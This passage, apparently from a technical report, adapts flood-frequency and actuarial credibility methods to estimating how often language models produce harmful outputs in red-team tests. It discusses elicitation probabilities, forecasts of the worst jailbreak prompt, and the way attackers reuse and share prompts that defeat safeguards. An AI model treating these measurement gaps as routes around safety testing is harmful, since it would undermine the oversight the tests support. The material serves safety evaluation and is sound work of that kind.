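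In a follow-up, *Usefulness of the Reversible Jump Markov Chain Monte Carlo Model in Regional Flood Frequency Analysis*, Ribatet, Sauguet and colleagues (2008) tested the model on simulated rivers, whose true flood levels are known, and found a weakness at longer return periods. They gave the target river only ten floods above a threshold. The table shows root-mean-square errors for rivers with heavy-tailed flood distributions at two levels, which are the 2-year and 100-year floods if two floods a year exceed the threshold.

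| Other sites in the pool | Flood | Index flood | Bayesian | Bayesian with point mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 sites, 50 floods each | 2-year | 19% | 12% | 12% |
| | 100-year | 23% | 32% | 22% |
| 14 sites, 50 floods each | 2-year | 19% | 11% | 10% |
| | 100-year | 22% | 29% | 19% |
| 19 sites, 18 or 30 floods each | 2-year | 19% | 12% | 10% |
| | 100-year | 22% | 57% | 28% |

The Bayesian model estimates the 2-year flood better than the index-flood method because it uses extra information about the index flood. For the 100-year flood, which depends on the tail shape, the index-flood method does better in all three pools, probably because the Bayesian model's prior on the shape is too wide. The prior's variance is the raw scatter of the other sites' shape estimates, which includes chance errors as well as real differences. The credibility estimator of the between-site variance subtracts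 the part due to chance. An overly wide prior would also explain why the model does worst with many short records, whose shape estimates are the noisiest.

The last column shows the proposed remedy, which is to give a positive probability to the possibility that the target has exactly the regional shape. The rest of the prior stays as before. The probability depends on the heterogeneity measure H:

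probability = e^(−H) / (1 + e^(−H)).

This is 0.50 at H = 0, 0.27 at H = 1 and 0.12 at H = 2. It restores most of the benefit of full pooling while letting the target's floods override the regional shape. But H barely responds to differences in tail shape. It also falls when sites are correlated, so a pool of rivers that flood together would get a stronger prior despite containing less information.

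The target's data can rarely correct a wrong regional shape. In another simulation, the target had 60 floods and the regional shape started with a probability of 50%. That probability rose to 86% when the regional shape was correct, and to 82% when it was either half the true value or one and a half times it. It rose to only 58% when the regional shape was twice the true value.

### Credibility for a Pareto exponent

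Actuaries often assume that large insurance claims follow a Pareto tail, in which a claim above a threshold u also exceeds x with probability (x/u)^(−α). A smaller exponent α means a heavier tail. Rytgaard applied credibility to this exponent in 1990.

The derivation is short because the logarithm of x/u, the log excess, follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. Let a class have N claims above u, and let S be the sum of their log excesses. The probability of these claims is proportional to α^N e^(−αS), and the class's own best estimate is N/S. Suppose exponents vary between classes according to a gamma distribution with shape a and rate b, and so with mean a/b. Its density is proportional to α^(a−1) e^(−bα). Multiplying the two gives another gamma distribution, with shape a + N and rate b + S. Its mean is

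(a + N)/(b + S) = [S/(S + b)] × (N/S) + [b/(S + b)] × (a/b).

The weight on the class's own estimate is therefore S/(S + b). A class with no claims above the threshold has S = 0, so its estimate is the portfolio's exponent.

Suppose a = 16 and b = 10, so exponents average 1.6 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Two classes have eight large claims each. In the first, S is 10 and the class's own exponent is 0.8, which would make the expected claim infinite. That exponent gets a weight of 0.50, and the pooled estimate is 1.2. In the second, S is 4 and the class's own exponent is 2.0. That exponent gets a weight of 0.29, and the pooled estimate is 1.71. The class whose tail looks heavier has more weight on its own estimate because the standard error of an estimated exponent is roughly α/√N, which is smaller when α is small.

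Bühlmann's formula needs only the mean and variance of the exponents across classes, and its weight depends only on the number of claims. Applied to the unbiased estimate (N − 1)/S, it gives

Z = (N − 2)/(N − 1 + m²/B),

where m and B are the mean and variance of the exponents. In the example m²/B is 16, so both classes get a weight of 6/23 = 0.26. The estimates are 1.37 and 1.64, closer together than before.

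As with skew, the best estimate of the exponent is not the best estimate of the tail. For the first class, an exponent of 1.2 puts the chance that a large claim exceeds 100 times the threshold at 0.40%. Averaging that chance over the full gamma distribution gives

[20/(20 + ln 100)]^24 = 0.69%.

The small exponents that are still possible raise the chance of a huge claim more than the large ones lower it. An insurer that needs this probability should therefore average it over the possible exponents instead of calculating it from the average exponent.

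### Pooled tail indices

Statisticians often work with the reciprocal of the exponent, the tail index γ = 1/α, which is larger for heavier tails. It is the negative of the GEV shape parameter used in the flood sections. The Hill estimator of γ is the average difference between the logs of the k largest observations and the log of the next largest. Its standard error is about γ/√k.

Daouia, Padoan and Stupfler (2021), in *Optimal pooling and distributed inference for the tail index and extreme quantiles*, work out how best to average Hill estimates from several samples that share one tail index. If the samples are independent, the weights that minimise the variance are k_j/k, where sample j contributes k_j of the k extremes. Each sample then keeps its own threshold and uses the pooled index to extrapolate from it:

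quantile = threshold × [k_j/(n_j p)]^γ,

where n_j is the sample's size and p is the small probability of exceeding the quantile. This resembles the index-flood method, with the threshold setting the scale.

The weights can also account for bias, which arises because few real tails are exactly Pareto. The approximation gets worse as the analyst includes smaller observations. The error-optimal weights minimise the pooled estimate's mean squared error, which is its squared bias plus its variance. If two independent estimates each have a variance of 0.010, and only the second is biased, by 0.1, the second should get a weight of one third instead of one half. This lowers the mean squared error from 0.0075 to 0.0067. However, the biases are hard to estimate. With 1,000 observations in total, Daouia and colleagues found that allowing for them often made confidence intervals worse.

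None of this is partial pooling, because every sample ends up with the same index. Daouia and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether the indices are equal. For independent samples, the statistic is

Λ = Σ_j k_j (γ_j − γ̄)²/γ_j²,

where γ_j is the Hill estimate for sample j and γ̄ is the average weighted by k_j/γ_j². With m samples and equal indices, Λ approximately follows a chi-square distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom.

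In the invented example below, γ̄ is 0.33 and Λ is 4.1, which is under the 5% limit of 5.99, so the test would let the analyst pool the samples fully. The last column instead uses the Bühlmann–Straub formulas, with k_j as the exposure and the square of the pooled index as the within-variance. The between-variance is 0.016 and K is 8.

| Sample | Extremes used | Own index | Fully pooled | Credibility |
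|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 70 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.31 |

For an event 100 times rarer than one at the threshold, the estimated size in sample 1 is 5 times the threshold under full pooling, 11 times under credibility weighting, and 16 times under the sample's own estimate. The factor of 11 is rough because it rests on only three samples. But passing the test does not show that 5 is right, because with ten extremes in a sample the test will miss large differences.

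Daouia and colleagues applied the test to monthly rainfall at eight Florida stations, each with 172 to 281 months of data. The test rejected the hypothesis that all eight share a common index. Estimates ranged from 0.32 to 0.34 at three northern stations and from 0.43 to 0.51 at five stations near the east coast, and the test did not reject a common index within either group. The groups make geographical sense, but they were defined partly from the estimates, so this result is weaker evidence of a shared index than if the groups had been chosen without them. For the most extreme quantile, the interval from the longest single record was about twice as wide as the pooled one.

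Their other example pools 9,134 car-insurance claims from five US states, and the test was far from rejecting a common index. The optimal weights gave intervals about 40% shorter than an earlier method that used 700 claims from each state. Nearly all of that gain comes from having more data, since going from 3,500 claims to 9,134 would by itself shorten the intervals by about 38% (√(3,500/9,134) ≈ 0.62). In a fairer comparison, which used all 798 claims from Kansas and all 3,150 from Missouri, weighting by sample size gave intervals about 20% shorter than equal weighting did.

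### Dependent and sparse samples

When samples share their extreme events, the variance-optimal weights use an estimate of how often pairs of samples are extreme together. For two samples with equal k, the best weights are still one half each, and the variance of the pooled index is

(γ²/k_j) × (1 + R)/2,

where R is 0 if extremes never coincide in the limit and 1 if they always do. R equals 2 − θ, where θ is the extremal coefficient used for the Danube. At θ = 1.5, the two samples are worth 1.33 independent ones. If every pair in a larger pool had the same dependence, an equally weighted pool would never be worth more than two. In the simulations by Daouia and colleagues, nominal 95% intervals from merging the data and treating them as independent sometimes covered the true index only 75% of the time.

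The theory behind these weights, tests and intervals assumes that k_j is large in every sample but still a small share of it. A record with five extremes does not meet that condition. Many such records can still give a good pooled index, because the chance errors of the separate Hill estimates average out. But Daouia and colleagues prove that if every k_j stays below some fixed number, their pooled estimate of an extreme quantile does not converge to the true value, however many samples the analyst adds. Each sample's threshold is then a biased estimate of the level it stands for, and averaging does not remove the bias.

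The Hill estimator also assumes a heavy tail. It is an average of positive numbers, so it gives a positive index even for data with an upper limit, such as floods on the Irish rivers with bounded tails. Before pooling the Florida stations, Daouia and colleagues used other estimators to check that the tails were heavy, but that check needs a fair number of extremes.

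## Model failure data compared with flood and claims data

A tester who sorts prompts into categories can record two kinds of data. The simpler is a count of failures in each category, such as 3 in 500 prompts, which resembles an insurer's record of how many policies had a claim. The other is each prompt's elicitation probability, the probability that the model's answer to that fixed prompt shows the unwanted behaviour. These probabilities are magnitudes, like the sizes of annual floods.

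### Measuring a prompt that rarely fails

A tester can estimate an elicitation probability by sampling many answers to the same prompt. If 2 of 100 answers are failures, the estimate is 2%, with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. If none are, the estimate is zero, but the true value could still be as high as 3%. With some models, the tester can instead use the output probabilities to calculate the probability of one exact answer. This method can measure far smaller values, but it misses every other wording of the same harmful answer.

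Sampling noise is a particular problem in the tail. Suppose 1,000 prompts all have a true elicitation probability of 2%, and the tester samples 100 answers to each. By chance, about four prompts will fail seven or more times, and about eleven will fail six times. The ten highest estimates will all be 6% or more, so the category will seem to contain a few unusually dangerous prompts even though all are equally dangerous. Sampling fresh answers to those ten prompts would expose the error.

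### Forecasting the most dangerous prompt

Jones and colleagues forecast how dangerous the worst prompt will be in a set far larger than the one they test. They base the forecast on each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the tested model replies to it with one particular harmful sentence. Their main experiment covers 19 questions about dangerous substances, ten chemical and nine biological. For each question, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 prompts meant to draw out the answer.

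The method turns each elicitation probability p into an elicitation score, −log(−log p). It then assumes that, for the highest scores,

log(share of prompts above a score) = a × score + b,

where a is negative. Every tenfold increase in the number of prompts therefore raises the expected top score by the same amount. Jones and colleagues fit this line by least squares to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set and extend it to larger numbers of prompts. In the invented example below, the first two rows come from a test of 1,000 prompts and the last two are forecasts.

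| Number of prompts | Score exceeded by one prompt in that number | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% |

Jones and colleagues made forecasts using 100 to 1,000 prompts and checked them on separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They compared the straight line with a log-normal fit, which uses all the scores and so depends mostly on ordinary prompts. The table gives the average error of each forecast in powers of ten.

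| Quantity forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability in the new set | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure, with one answer per prompt | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, and 2.4 is a factor of about 250. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of the straight-line forecasts of the worst prompt were within a factor of ten. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average, the other 28% missed by more than three powers of ten on average. Most of the probabilities are tiny, so the average absolute error was below 0.02.

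The straight line underestimated the worst prompt in 34% of forecasts, and the log-normal fit did so in 72%. Jones and colleagues say that an unbiased method would underestimate it half the time. But their forecast for the worst of n prompts is the level that one prompt in n exceeds. Even an exact estimate of that level would be too low 63% of the time, just as T years have a 63% chance of including a T-year flood. Because the line was too low in only 34% of forecasts, it usually overestimates. In a related experiment, the overestimate grew with the length of the forecast. Overestimating is the safer error for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

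In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues counted any answer that contained a key term, instead of one exact sentence. They sampled 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts, and 500 for questions where fewer than ten prompts had produced a failure. The forecasts had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that the worst prompt in the test would remain the worst gave an error of 0.47.

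### What the 19 questions share

Jones and colleagues fit a separate slope and intercept for each question and describe no shared fitted parameter. The questions share the instructions for writing prompts, the model that wrote the prompts, and the assumption of a straight line. In hydrological terms, that assumption gives every record a Gumbel tail, which has a shape parameter of zero. Jones and colleagues therefore assume the tail shape, whereas the index-flood method estimates a common shape from the pooled records. They support the choice by analogy with the way a model's errors shrink during training, and suggest testing the fit of other tails in future work.

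In the invented example, the slope is a larger source of error than the shape. Even the most efficient estimate of the slope from ten independent scores has a standard error of about a third of its value. If the slope, the rise in score per tenfold increase, is a third smaller or larger than in the table, the forecast for 100,000 prompts changes from 19% to 10% or 31%. If the slope at the 1-in-1,000 level is right but the tail shape is +0.1 or −0.1 in the hydrologists' sign convention, the forecast changes to 13% or 28%.

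When Jones and colleagues averaged their forecasts of the share of dangerous prompts over many random evaluation sets for the same question, the error fell from 0.80 to 0.38, which is direct evidence that chance in the choice of evaluation set matters. Pooling across questions might give some of the same benefit if their slopes are similar, but the experiment only added prompts for the same question. The 19 questions also overlap in subject, since three of the nine biological ones concern the same virus.

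### Failures come from few prompts

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, tested four models on about 225 prompts, five from each risk category of a safety benchmark. With three answers per prompt, 81.7% of prompt-model pairs showed no failure, and a small subset of pairs produced most of the failures. Sampling 20 to 100 answers per prompt revealed large differences between prompts in the same category that the category averages had hidden.

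Broadwater concludes that testing with few answers underestimates failure rates. A larger follow-up, *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026), supports a narrower claim. It tested two small models on 5,694 prompts, first with five answers per prompt and then, in a separate run, with 150.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, 5 answers per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
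| Failure rate, 150 answers per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with a failure, 5 answers | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with a failure, 150 answers | 1,554 | 290 |

Five answers per prompt were enough to estimate the average failure rate, but they missed 790 of the 1,554 prompts that failed in Qwen's longer run and 214 of the 290 that failed in Gemma's.

This concentration greatly reduces what repeated answers reveal about a category. All of Qwen's failures in the longer run came from 27% of the prompts, which failed 28% of the time on average. Differences between prompts must then account for at least a fraction ρ = 0.22 of the variance in outcomes. For estimating the average rate, n answers to one prompt are worth

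n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

single answers to different prompts. With n = 150, this is fewer than five. The same calculation for Gemma gives about eight. A credibility formula for prompt categories should therefore measure exposure mainly by the number of prompts. A tester who counted every answer as a separate observation would give the category's own record far too much weight.

Broadwater and Broadwater also tried to predict which prompts with no failure in five answers would fail in the longer run. They trained a statistical model on the wording and meaning of prompts, and tested it only on prompts whose intents were not in the training data. The 10% of prompts it ranked riskiest contained 25% of the hidden failures for Qwen and 19% for Gemma. Ranking prompts by how many of their 20 nearest neighbours in meaning had failed worked almost as well. This somewhat supports pooling by similarity, as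 hydrologists do for a river without a gauge. But most hidden failures were outside the riskiest 10%, and the study did not test the ranking on new domains or changed systems.

Measurement error may be a bigger problem than chance. Another language model judged which answers were failures, and a human annotator agreed with it on 80% of 200 answers. Of the 100 answers that the judge labelled safe, the annotator counted 19 as failures. If those 100 were typical of answers labelled safe, the true failure rate of both models would be around 20% or higher, far above the 7.5% and 0.63% in the table. Pooling categories would not correct this error, because the same judge scored them all.

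### Failure rates depend on how people write the prompts

A failure rate also needs a stated source of prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) defines an artificial one. Its method, RARETRAP, turns random numbers into prompts using the vocabulary of a second, surrogate language model, so other testers can draw from the same distribution. It then estimates how often the tested model gives extremely long or repetitive answers.

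Such answers can be too rare to find by ordinary sampling, so RARETRAP works in stages. It keeps the prompts with the most extreme answers, generates variations that are at least as extreme, and repeats with a higher threshold. The estimated probability is the product of the shares kept at each stage. If three stages each keep the most extreme tenth, and 40% of the last set exceed the target, the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.4 = 0.04%.

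Eshra and colleagues tested ten open-weight models and two frontier models, and found that the probability of long and repetitive answers varied substantially with both the model and the prompt distribution. They describe their results as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use. The study covers only this behaviour, but the same caution applies to any prompt category. A prompt that appears once in 100,000 under one set of instructions to the prompt-writing model could be common under another.

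### Pooling already tried on AI systems

Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, group prompts into clusters by similarity of meaning and assume one success rate per cluster. They estimate the number of clusters along with the rates. The method pools data fully within each cluster but not between clusters. In tests on four sets of attack prompts and two small models, with 25 answers per prompt, clustering reduced prediction errors by 4% to 73% compared with simpler methods. Treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent observations by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

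Clustering can change the measured gap between two models. On one set of prompts, the simple average gave success rates of 31% and 21% for the two models, while one version of the cluster method gave 26% and 24%. Part of this change arises because the cluster method gives every cluster equal weight regardless of size, so it estimates a different quantity from the simple average.

The method also starts with a uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely. This is a poor choice for rare events. If a cluster contains one prompt and the event never occurs in 25 answers, its estimated rate is still 1/27, or 3.7%. In a set where the simple average was 4%, giving each prompt its own cluster raised the estimate to 7%.

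Partial pooling appears in Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*. Subdomains such as Python and C++ coding share a prior with mean μ and strength ν. For given values of these two parameters, a subdomain with C successes in N tasks has an estimated success rate of

(C + νμ) / (N + ν).

This is a credibility formula with K = ν. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use a range of priors for μ and ν and report the resulting range of estimates. This is useful when failures are rare, because the result may depend heavily on the prior. They treat broad domains such as coding and law as independent, reasoning that these require different skills. That may be reasonable for ordinary mistakes, but it is less so for safety failures if the same misleading wording causes failures in both domains.

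In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026) uses partial pooling to decide when a tester has enough data. The method shares information between the items of a task and stops sampling once the 97% interval for the success rate is narrower than a limit the tester sets. With a limit of 5 percentage points, it would have needed 57% to 97% fewer answers in nine trials of about 200 items with ten answers each, and would have changed the scores by an average of 0.006 on a 0-to-1 scale.

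An interval of 5 percentage points is too wide for rare failures. Under a uniform prior, about 80 answers without a failure would be enough to stop testing, although the true failure rate could still be several per cent. Pilditch includes a safeguard that makes the method more cautious when the measured success rate is below 1%. The nine trials did not use it because their lowest success rate was about 5%, but an appendix tests it separately. The safeguard applies only to rates near zero, so a tester looking for rare failures has to score a failure as 1 and a safe answer as 0.

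The closest use of insurance methods concerns self-driving cars. Jang's *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) estimates crash rates from 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four American metropolitan areas. ("Operational design domain" means the conditions in which a system is meant to drive.) The model extends Bühlmann and Straub's formula with separate effects for cities, software versions and combinations of the two. When estimating a city's crash rate, it can also give more weight to data from cities with similar roads and pedestrian traffic.

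The model gave each city's own record a weight between 0.12 and 0.46. Jang tested it by leaving out one city at a time and predicting its crashes from the others, and partial pooling clearly beat no pooling. It was harder to tell whether the measure of similarity helped, and Jang estimated that detecting its advantage would take about twelve cities. With only four, the results also depended on a judgement about how much cities can differ. A common default assumption gave predictions for new cities that ranged over several orders of magnitude, so Jang chose a tighter one.

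| Study | Records combined | Quantity | Pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llewellyn and colleagues | Prompts in a cluster | Mean success rate | Full within clusters |
| Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues | Subdomains in a domain | Mean success rate | Partial within domains |
| Pilditch | Items in a task | Success rate or typical score | Partial within tasks |
| Jang | Cities and software versions | Mean crash rate | Partial |
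| Jones and colleagues | None | Upper tail of elicitation probabilities | None |

The first four studies pool means or typical scores, and Jones and colleagues estimate a tail without pooling. None of the five applies the index-flood method to prompt categories or shares a fitted tail across categories.

### Where the comparison holds

Actuarial credibility formulas apply to failure counts with little change if each prompt contributes one independent answer, because the counts then have the same form as yes-or-no insurance claims.

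The flood comparison needs elicitation probabilities, which let an analyst check whether the tails of different categories have the same slope or shape. The index-flood method has no exact equivalent for these probabilities. It divides each flood by the river's typical flood, which leaves a quantity with no units. Elicitation probabilities cannot exceed 1, so dividing them by a typical value would give each category a different upper limit. Elicitation scores have no upper limit, so an analyst could subtract a typical score instead, but nobody has shown that this gives different categories similar tails.

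### People choose the prompts and the categories

Testers choose their prompts, whereas hydrologists don't choose which storms enter the record. Testers often write variations on attacks that have worked before, and a set of near-copies can make a category look dangerous or safe and make the estimate seem more precise than it is. The categories are also a choice. The benchmark used by Broadwater and Broadwater takes its categories from government regulations and company policies, which group prompts by the harm they could cause. But the model may fail for reasons that have more to do with wording, such as a request being disguised as fiction.

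A good grouping for one model may not suit another. Broadwater and Broadwater found that simple text features, such as length and readability, predicted Qwen's hidden failures well. The tenth of prompts rated riskiest by these features failed 2.48 times as often as average for Qwen, but only 1.12 times as often for Gemma. Features based on meaning worked better for Gemma, with a ratio of 1.73. A tester who reuses groups from an earlier model should therefore check them again on the new one.

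### One model answers every category

A flaw in a model can make many categories fail together, just as a storm can make neighbouring rivers flood together. Suppose 5% of the ways in which users phrase requests would defeat the model's safeguards on any topic. A tester writes 20 phrasings and uses each in 50 categories, which gives 1,000 prompts. The chance that all 1,000 miss the flaw is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. With 1,000 independently chosen phrasings, it would be practically zero. The 50 clean categories therefore give one another less support than they appear to, because they all depend on the same 20 phrasings.

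Unlike a storm, a flaw in a model persists, so a tester who finds a phrasing that defeats the model in one category can try it in the other 49 the same day. Hosking and Wallis had to judge whether the 1972 flood on Western Run could equally have happened at Blue Mount, because nobody could repeat the storm over the other river. Repeating a prompt in another category takes little effort and can show directly whether the two categories share a cause of failure.

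### Users adapt and models change

Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, and their attackers do not learn from the model's answers. Real attackers can repeat whatever works. A prompt that fails 28% of the time, the average for Qwen's failing prompts, has a 96% chance of failing at least once in ten tries. Once users share such a prompt, its original rarity no longer limits how often it is used. Flood records have no counterpart to this, since floods are not deliberately aimed at the weakest point in a flood defence.

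A new version of the model can also make the earlier failure data invalid. Climate and land use usually change a river over years or decades, but Jang treats every software release as a sudden change in the insured risk. The developer may also have trained the new version on the failures that the old test found. A low failure rate on those prompts is then weak evidence about the rest of the category.

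Old prompts are still useful because testers can run them through a new model and measure its failures directly. Insurers similarly apply old weather records to today's buildings, but they simulate the losses. Answers from the old version could serve as one more record in the pool, with a weight that depends on how much failure rates have changed between past versions. After a major redesign, there may be little reason to give them any weight.

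### Testers can collect more data

A hydrologist with a 30-year record must wait ten years for a 40-year one, whereas Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of their questions. For a category where prompts are easy to generate, more testing may be better than pooling. If K is 500 prompts, the category's own record gets a weight of 0.50 with 500 prompts and 0.91 with 5,000, at which point pooling changes the estimate little.

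To show with 95% confidence that a model's failure rate is below one in a million in every category, a tester needs about three million independent prompts per category, with no failures. Some tests are expensive even in small numbers, because experts must judge the answers or the model must complete a long task. Pilditch notes that a single task in some benchmarks can cost hundreds of dollars. This expense makes borrowing data from other categories more attractive, but it also limits how many prompts are available to check whether the categories are alike.

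## Pooling failure data across prompt categories, step by step

The procedure below is inferred from flood and insurance practice, with changes where prompts differ from rivers and policies. Nobody has tested it as a whole. The tester fixes the categories before seeing any failures, decides whether to estimate a rate or a tail, and screens the records. The next steps are to test whether the categories differ, decide how much weight to give each category's own record, and check the estimates on held-out data. The tester then reports each category's own estimate next to the pooled one. The failure counts and scores in the worked examples are invented.

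### Fix the categories before seeing failures

A tester who draws categories around the observed failures will find differences between them even if every prompt is equally dangerous, just as sorting 60 identical rivers by L-CV produced three different growth curves. Medical researchers face the same problem when comparing a drug's effect across groups of patients. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) covers trials that name 10 to 30 subgroups in advance, and still lists over-interpretation of extreme subgroups as a risk. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) wants testers to publicly register their harm categories, target rates, sampling strategy and decision criteria before anyone decides on deployment.

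Categories based on the type of harm are easy to explain and match the decisions a developer must make. Categories based on wording, such as role-play or translated requests, may follow the causes of failure more closely. A tester can form either kind from the text of the prompts, without using the failures. Ready-made categories often contain smaller groups of similar prompts. Llewellyn and colleagues measured this clustering with the Hopkins statistic, which is near 0.5 for randomly scattered prompts and near 1 for tightly clustered ones. It ranged from 0.61 to 0.88 within the categories of two safety benchmarks.

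One model can group prompts by both topic and wording. Trial statisticians who divide patients in several ways either fit a separate model for each division or fit one model to all of them. A joint model of topic and wording could show that role-play prompts fail on every topic. But 24 failures spread over the 30 combinations of six topics and five wordings average less than one per combination, so a test this small supports only one grouping.

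A tester who later sees a better grouping can still adopt it, but should check it on fresh prompts first.

### Choose a rate or a tail

If each user sends one prompt from the tested source and gets one answer, the chance of at least one failure in a given number of independent prompts depends only on the average failure rate, not on whether a few prompts cause most of the failures. Rates are therefore enough to estimate the risk of failure in ordinary use, and calculating them requires only simple counts and no assumption about tail shape.

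The tail matters when people can repeat or share the prompt that works best. It can also provide information when no category has produced a failure, if the tester can measure very small elicitation probabilities. But the tail estimate requires a stronger assumption, because it extends a line beyond the data. A tester worried about both ordinary users and determined attackers needs both estimates.

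### Screen the records

Hydrologists check for copying errors and relocated gauges before they pool records. In prompt data, the equivalent errors are often in the scoring. A judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000 would add about two failures to every category of 2,000 prompts, which could be most of the failures in a safe category. The tester should read every flagged answer, which takes little time when there are 24, and a random sample of the unflagged ones.

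The discordancy measure D does not help with six categories because it cannot exceed 5/3. As with rivers, a high value alone does not justify removing a category.

The tester also has to decide what counts as one trial. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. This gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that fail. But Anthropic sampled five answers per prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, so the rate per answer, which is what users experience, is unknown. Kaur also warns that an adaptive attack in which an expert sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, is one trial, not 100.

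### Six failure rates worked through

A tester runs 2,000 prompts in each of six categories and samples one answer to each.

| Category | Failures | Own rate | Pooled estimate, all six | Pooled estimate without malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 1 | 0.05% | 0.086% | 0.12% |
| Drugs | 2 | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| Weapons | 2 | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| Privacy | 3 | 0.15% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
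| Harassment | 4 | 0.20% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| Malware | 12 | 0.60% | 0.50% | – |

The average is 24/12,000 = 0.20%, or four failures per category. A chi-square test compares the counts with this average:

(9 + 4 + 4 + 1 + 0 + 64)/4 = 20.5.

Identical categories would give about 5, and would reach 20.5 only about once in 1,000 tests. The six categories therefore seem to differ.

Credibility weighting uses the size of these differences to set the weight. For yes-or-no outcomes, the within-variance is the average of rate × (1 − rate), which is 0.0019936 here (after a tiny correction for sample size). The chance variance of a category's rate is this number divided by 2,000, or 0.997 × 10⁻⁶. The observed variance of the six rates is 4.100 × 10⁻⁶, so

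between-variance = (4.100 − 0.997) × 10⁻⁶ = 3.103 × 10⁻⁶

K = 0.0019936/(3.103 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 642

Z = 2,000/(2,000 + 642) = 0.76.

The fraud estimate is 0.76 × 0.05% + 0.24 × 0.20% = 0.086%, and the malware estimate is 0.76 × 0.60% + 0.24 × 0.20% = 0.50%.

Small changes in a failure rate can matter in practice. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues define reliability as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure. For 1,000 fraud prompts, reliability is 61% at the category's own rate and 42% at the pooled estimate.

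Nearly all the evidence that the categories differ comes from malware. Without malware, the average falls to 0.12%, and the variance of the remaining rates is 0.325 × 10⁻⁶, less than the 0.599 × 10⁻⁶ expected from chance. The estimated between-variance is therefore negative, so Z is zero and all five remaining categories get 0.12%. Removing malware, the most dangerous category, raises the estimate for fraud, the safest, from 0.086% to 0.12%. This happens even though the pool's average is lower, because fraud's own record no longer gets any weight.

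Both fraud estimates are defensible. With malware in the pool, the data show that categories can differ a lot, so fraud's low rate might be real. Without malware, the five remaining categories look alike, and fraud's single failure is weak evidence that it is safer. If the tester had a reason before the test to expect malware to differ, a separate estimate for it makes sense. Otherwise it is best to report both sets of results, because a weight that depends on one category out of six is unreliable.

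A full hierarchical model can replace these formulas. AI 800-3, a report by the US standards institute NIST, compares mixed models (a common form of hierarchical model) with simpler methods. Well-specified mixed models gave similar estimates of accuracy and estimated the uncertainty more efficiently, but they rely on more assumptions, some of which can be checked against the data. Luettgau and colleagues choose between such models using information criteria similar to the BIC. With only six categories, the result depends on malware whichever model is used.

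### Correcting for prompts built from templates

The calculation so far treats the 2,000 prompts in a category as independent. Suppose instead that the tester wrote 200 templates per category and made ten prompts from each. If one prompt from a template fails, the others are more likely to fail too. The usual correction is the design effect, the same factor that discounts repeated answers to one prompt:

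design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a template. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) credits the idea to Kish's work on survey sampling in 1965. The design effect multiplies the variance of an estimate, so it widens a confidence interval by its square root.

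With m = 10 and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 3.7 and the interval is 1.9 times as wide. The chance variance of a category's rate rises from 0.997 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.688 × 10⁻⁶. Subtracting that from the observed 4.100 × 10⁻⁶ leaves a between-variance of only 0.412 × 10⁻⁶, and so

Z = 0.412/4.100 = 0.10.

The failure counts are the same as before, but chance can now explain most of the differences between them. The chi-square statistic falls from 20.5 to 5.5, close to what identical categories would give. K rises from 642 to about 17,900 prompts.

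| ρ | Design effect | Z | Fraud | Malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.76 | 0.086% | 0.50% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.54 | 0.12% | 0.42% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.32 | 0.15% | 0.33% |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 0.10 | 0.18% | 0.24% |

If the correlation within templates were ρ = 0.35, the estimated variance between categories would be negative. The estimate for malware therefore depends more on this correlation than on anything else in the calculation.

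A correlation near 0.3 is realistic, at least for repeated answers to one prompt. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which studies when models name individual people, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so the 2,400 answers gave about as much information as 407 independent ones.

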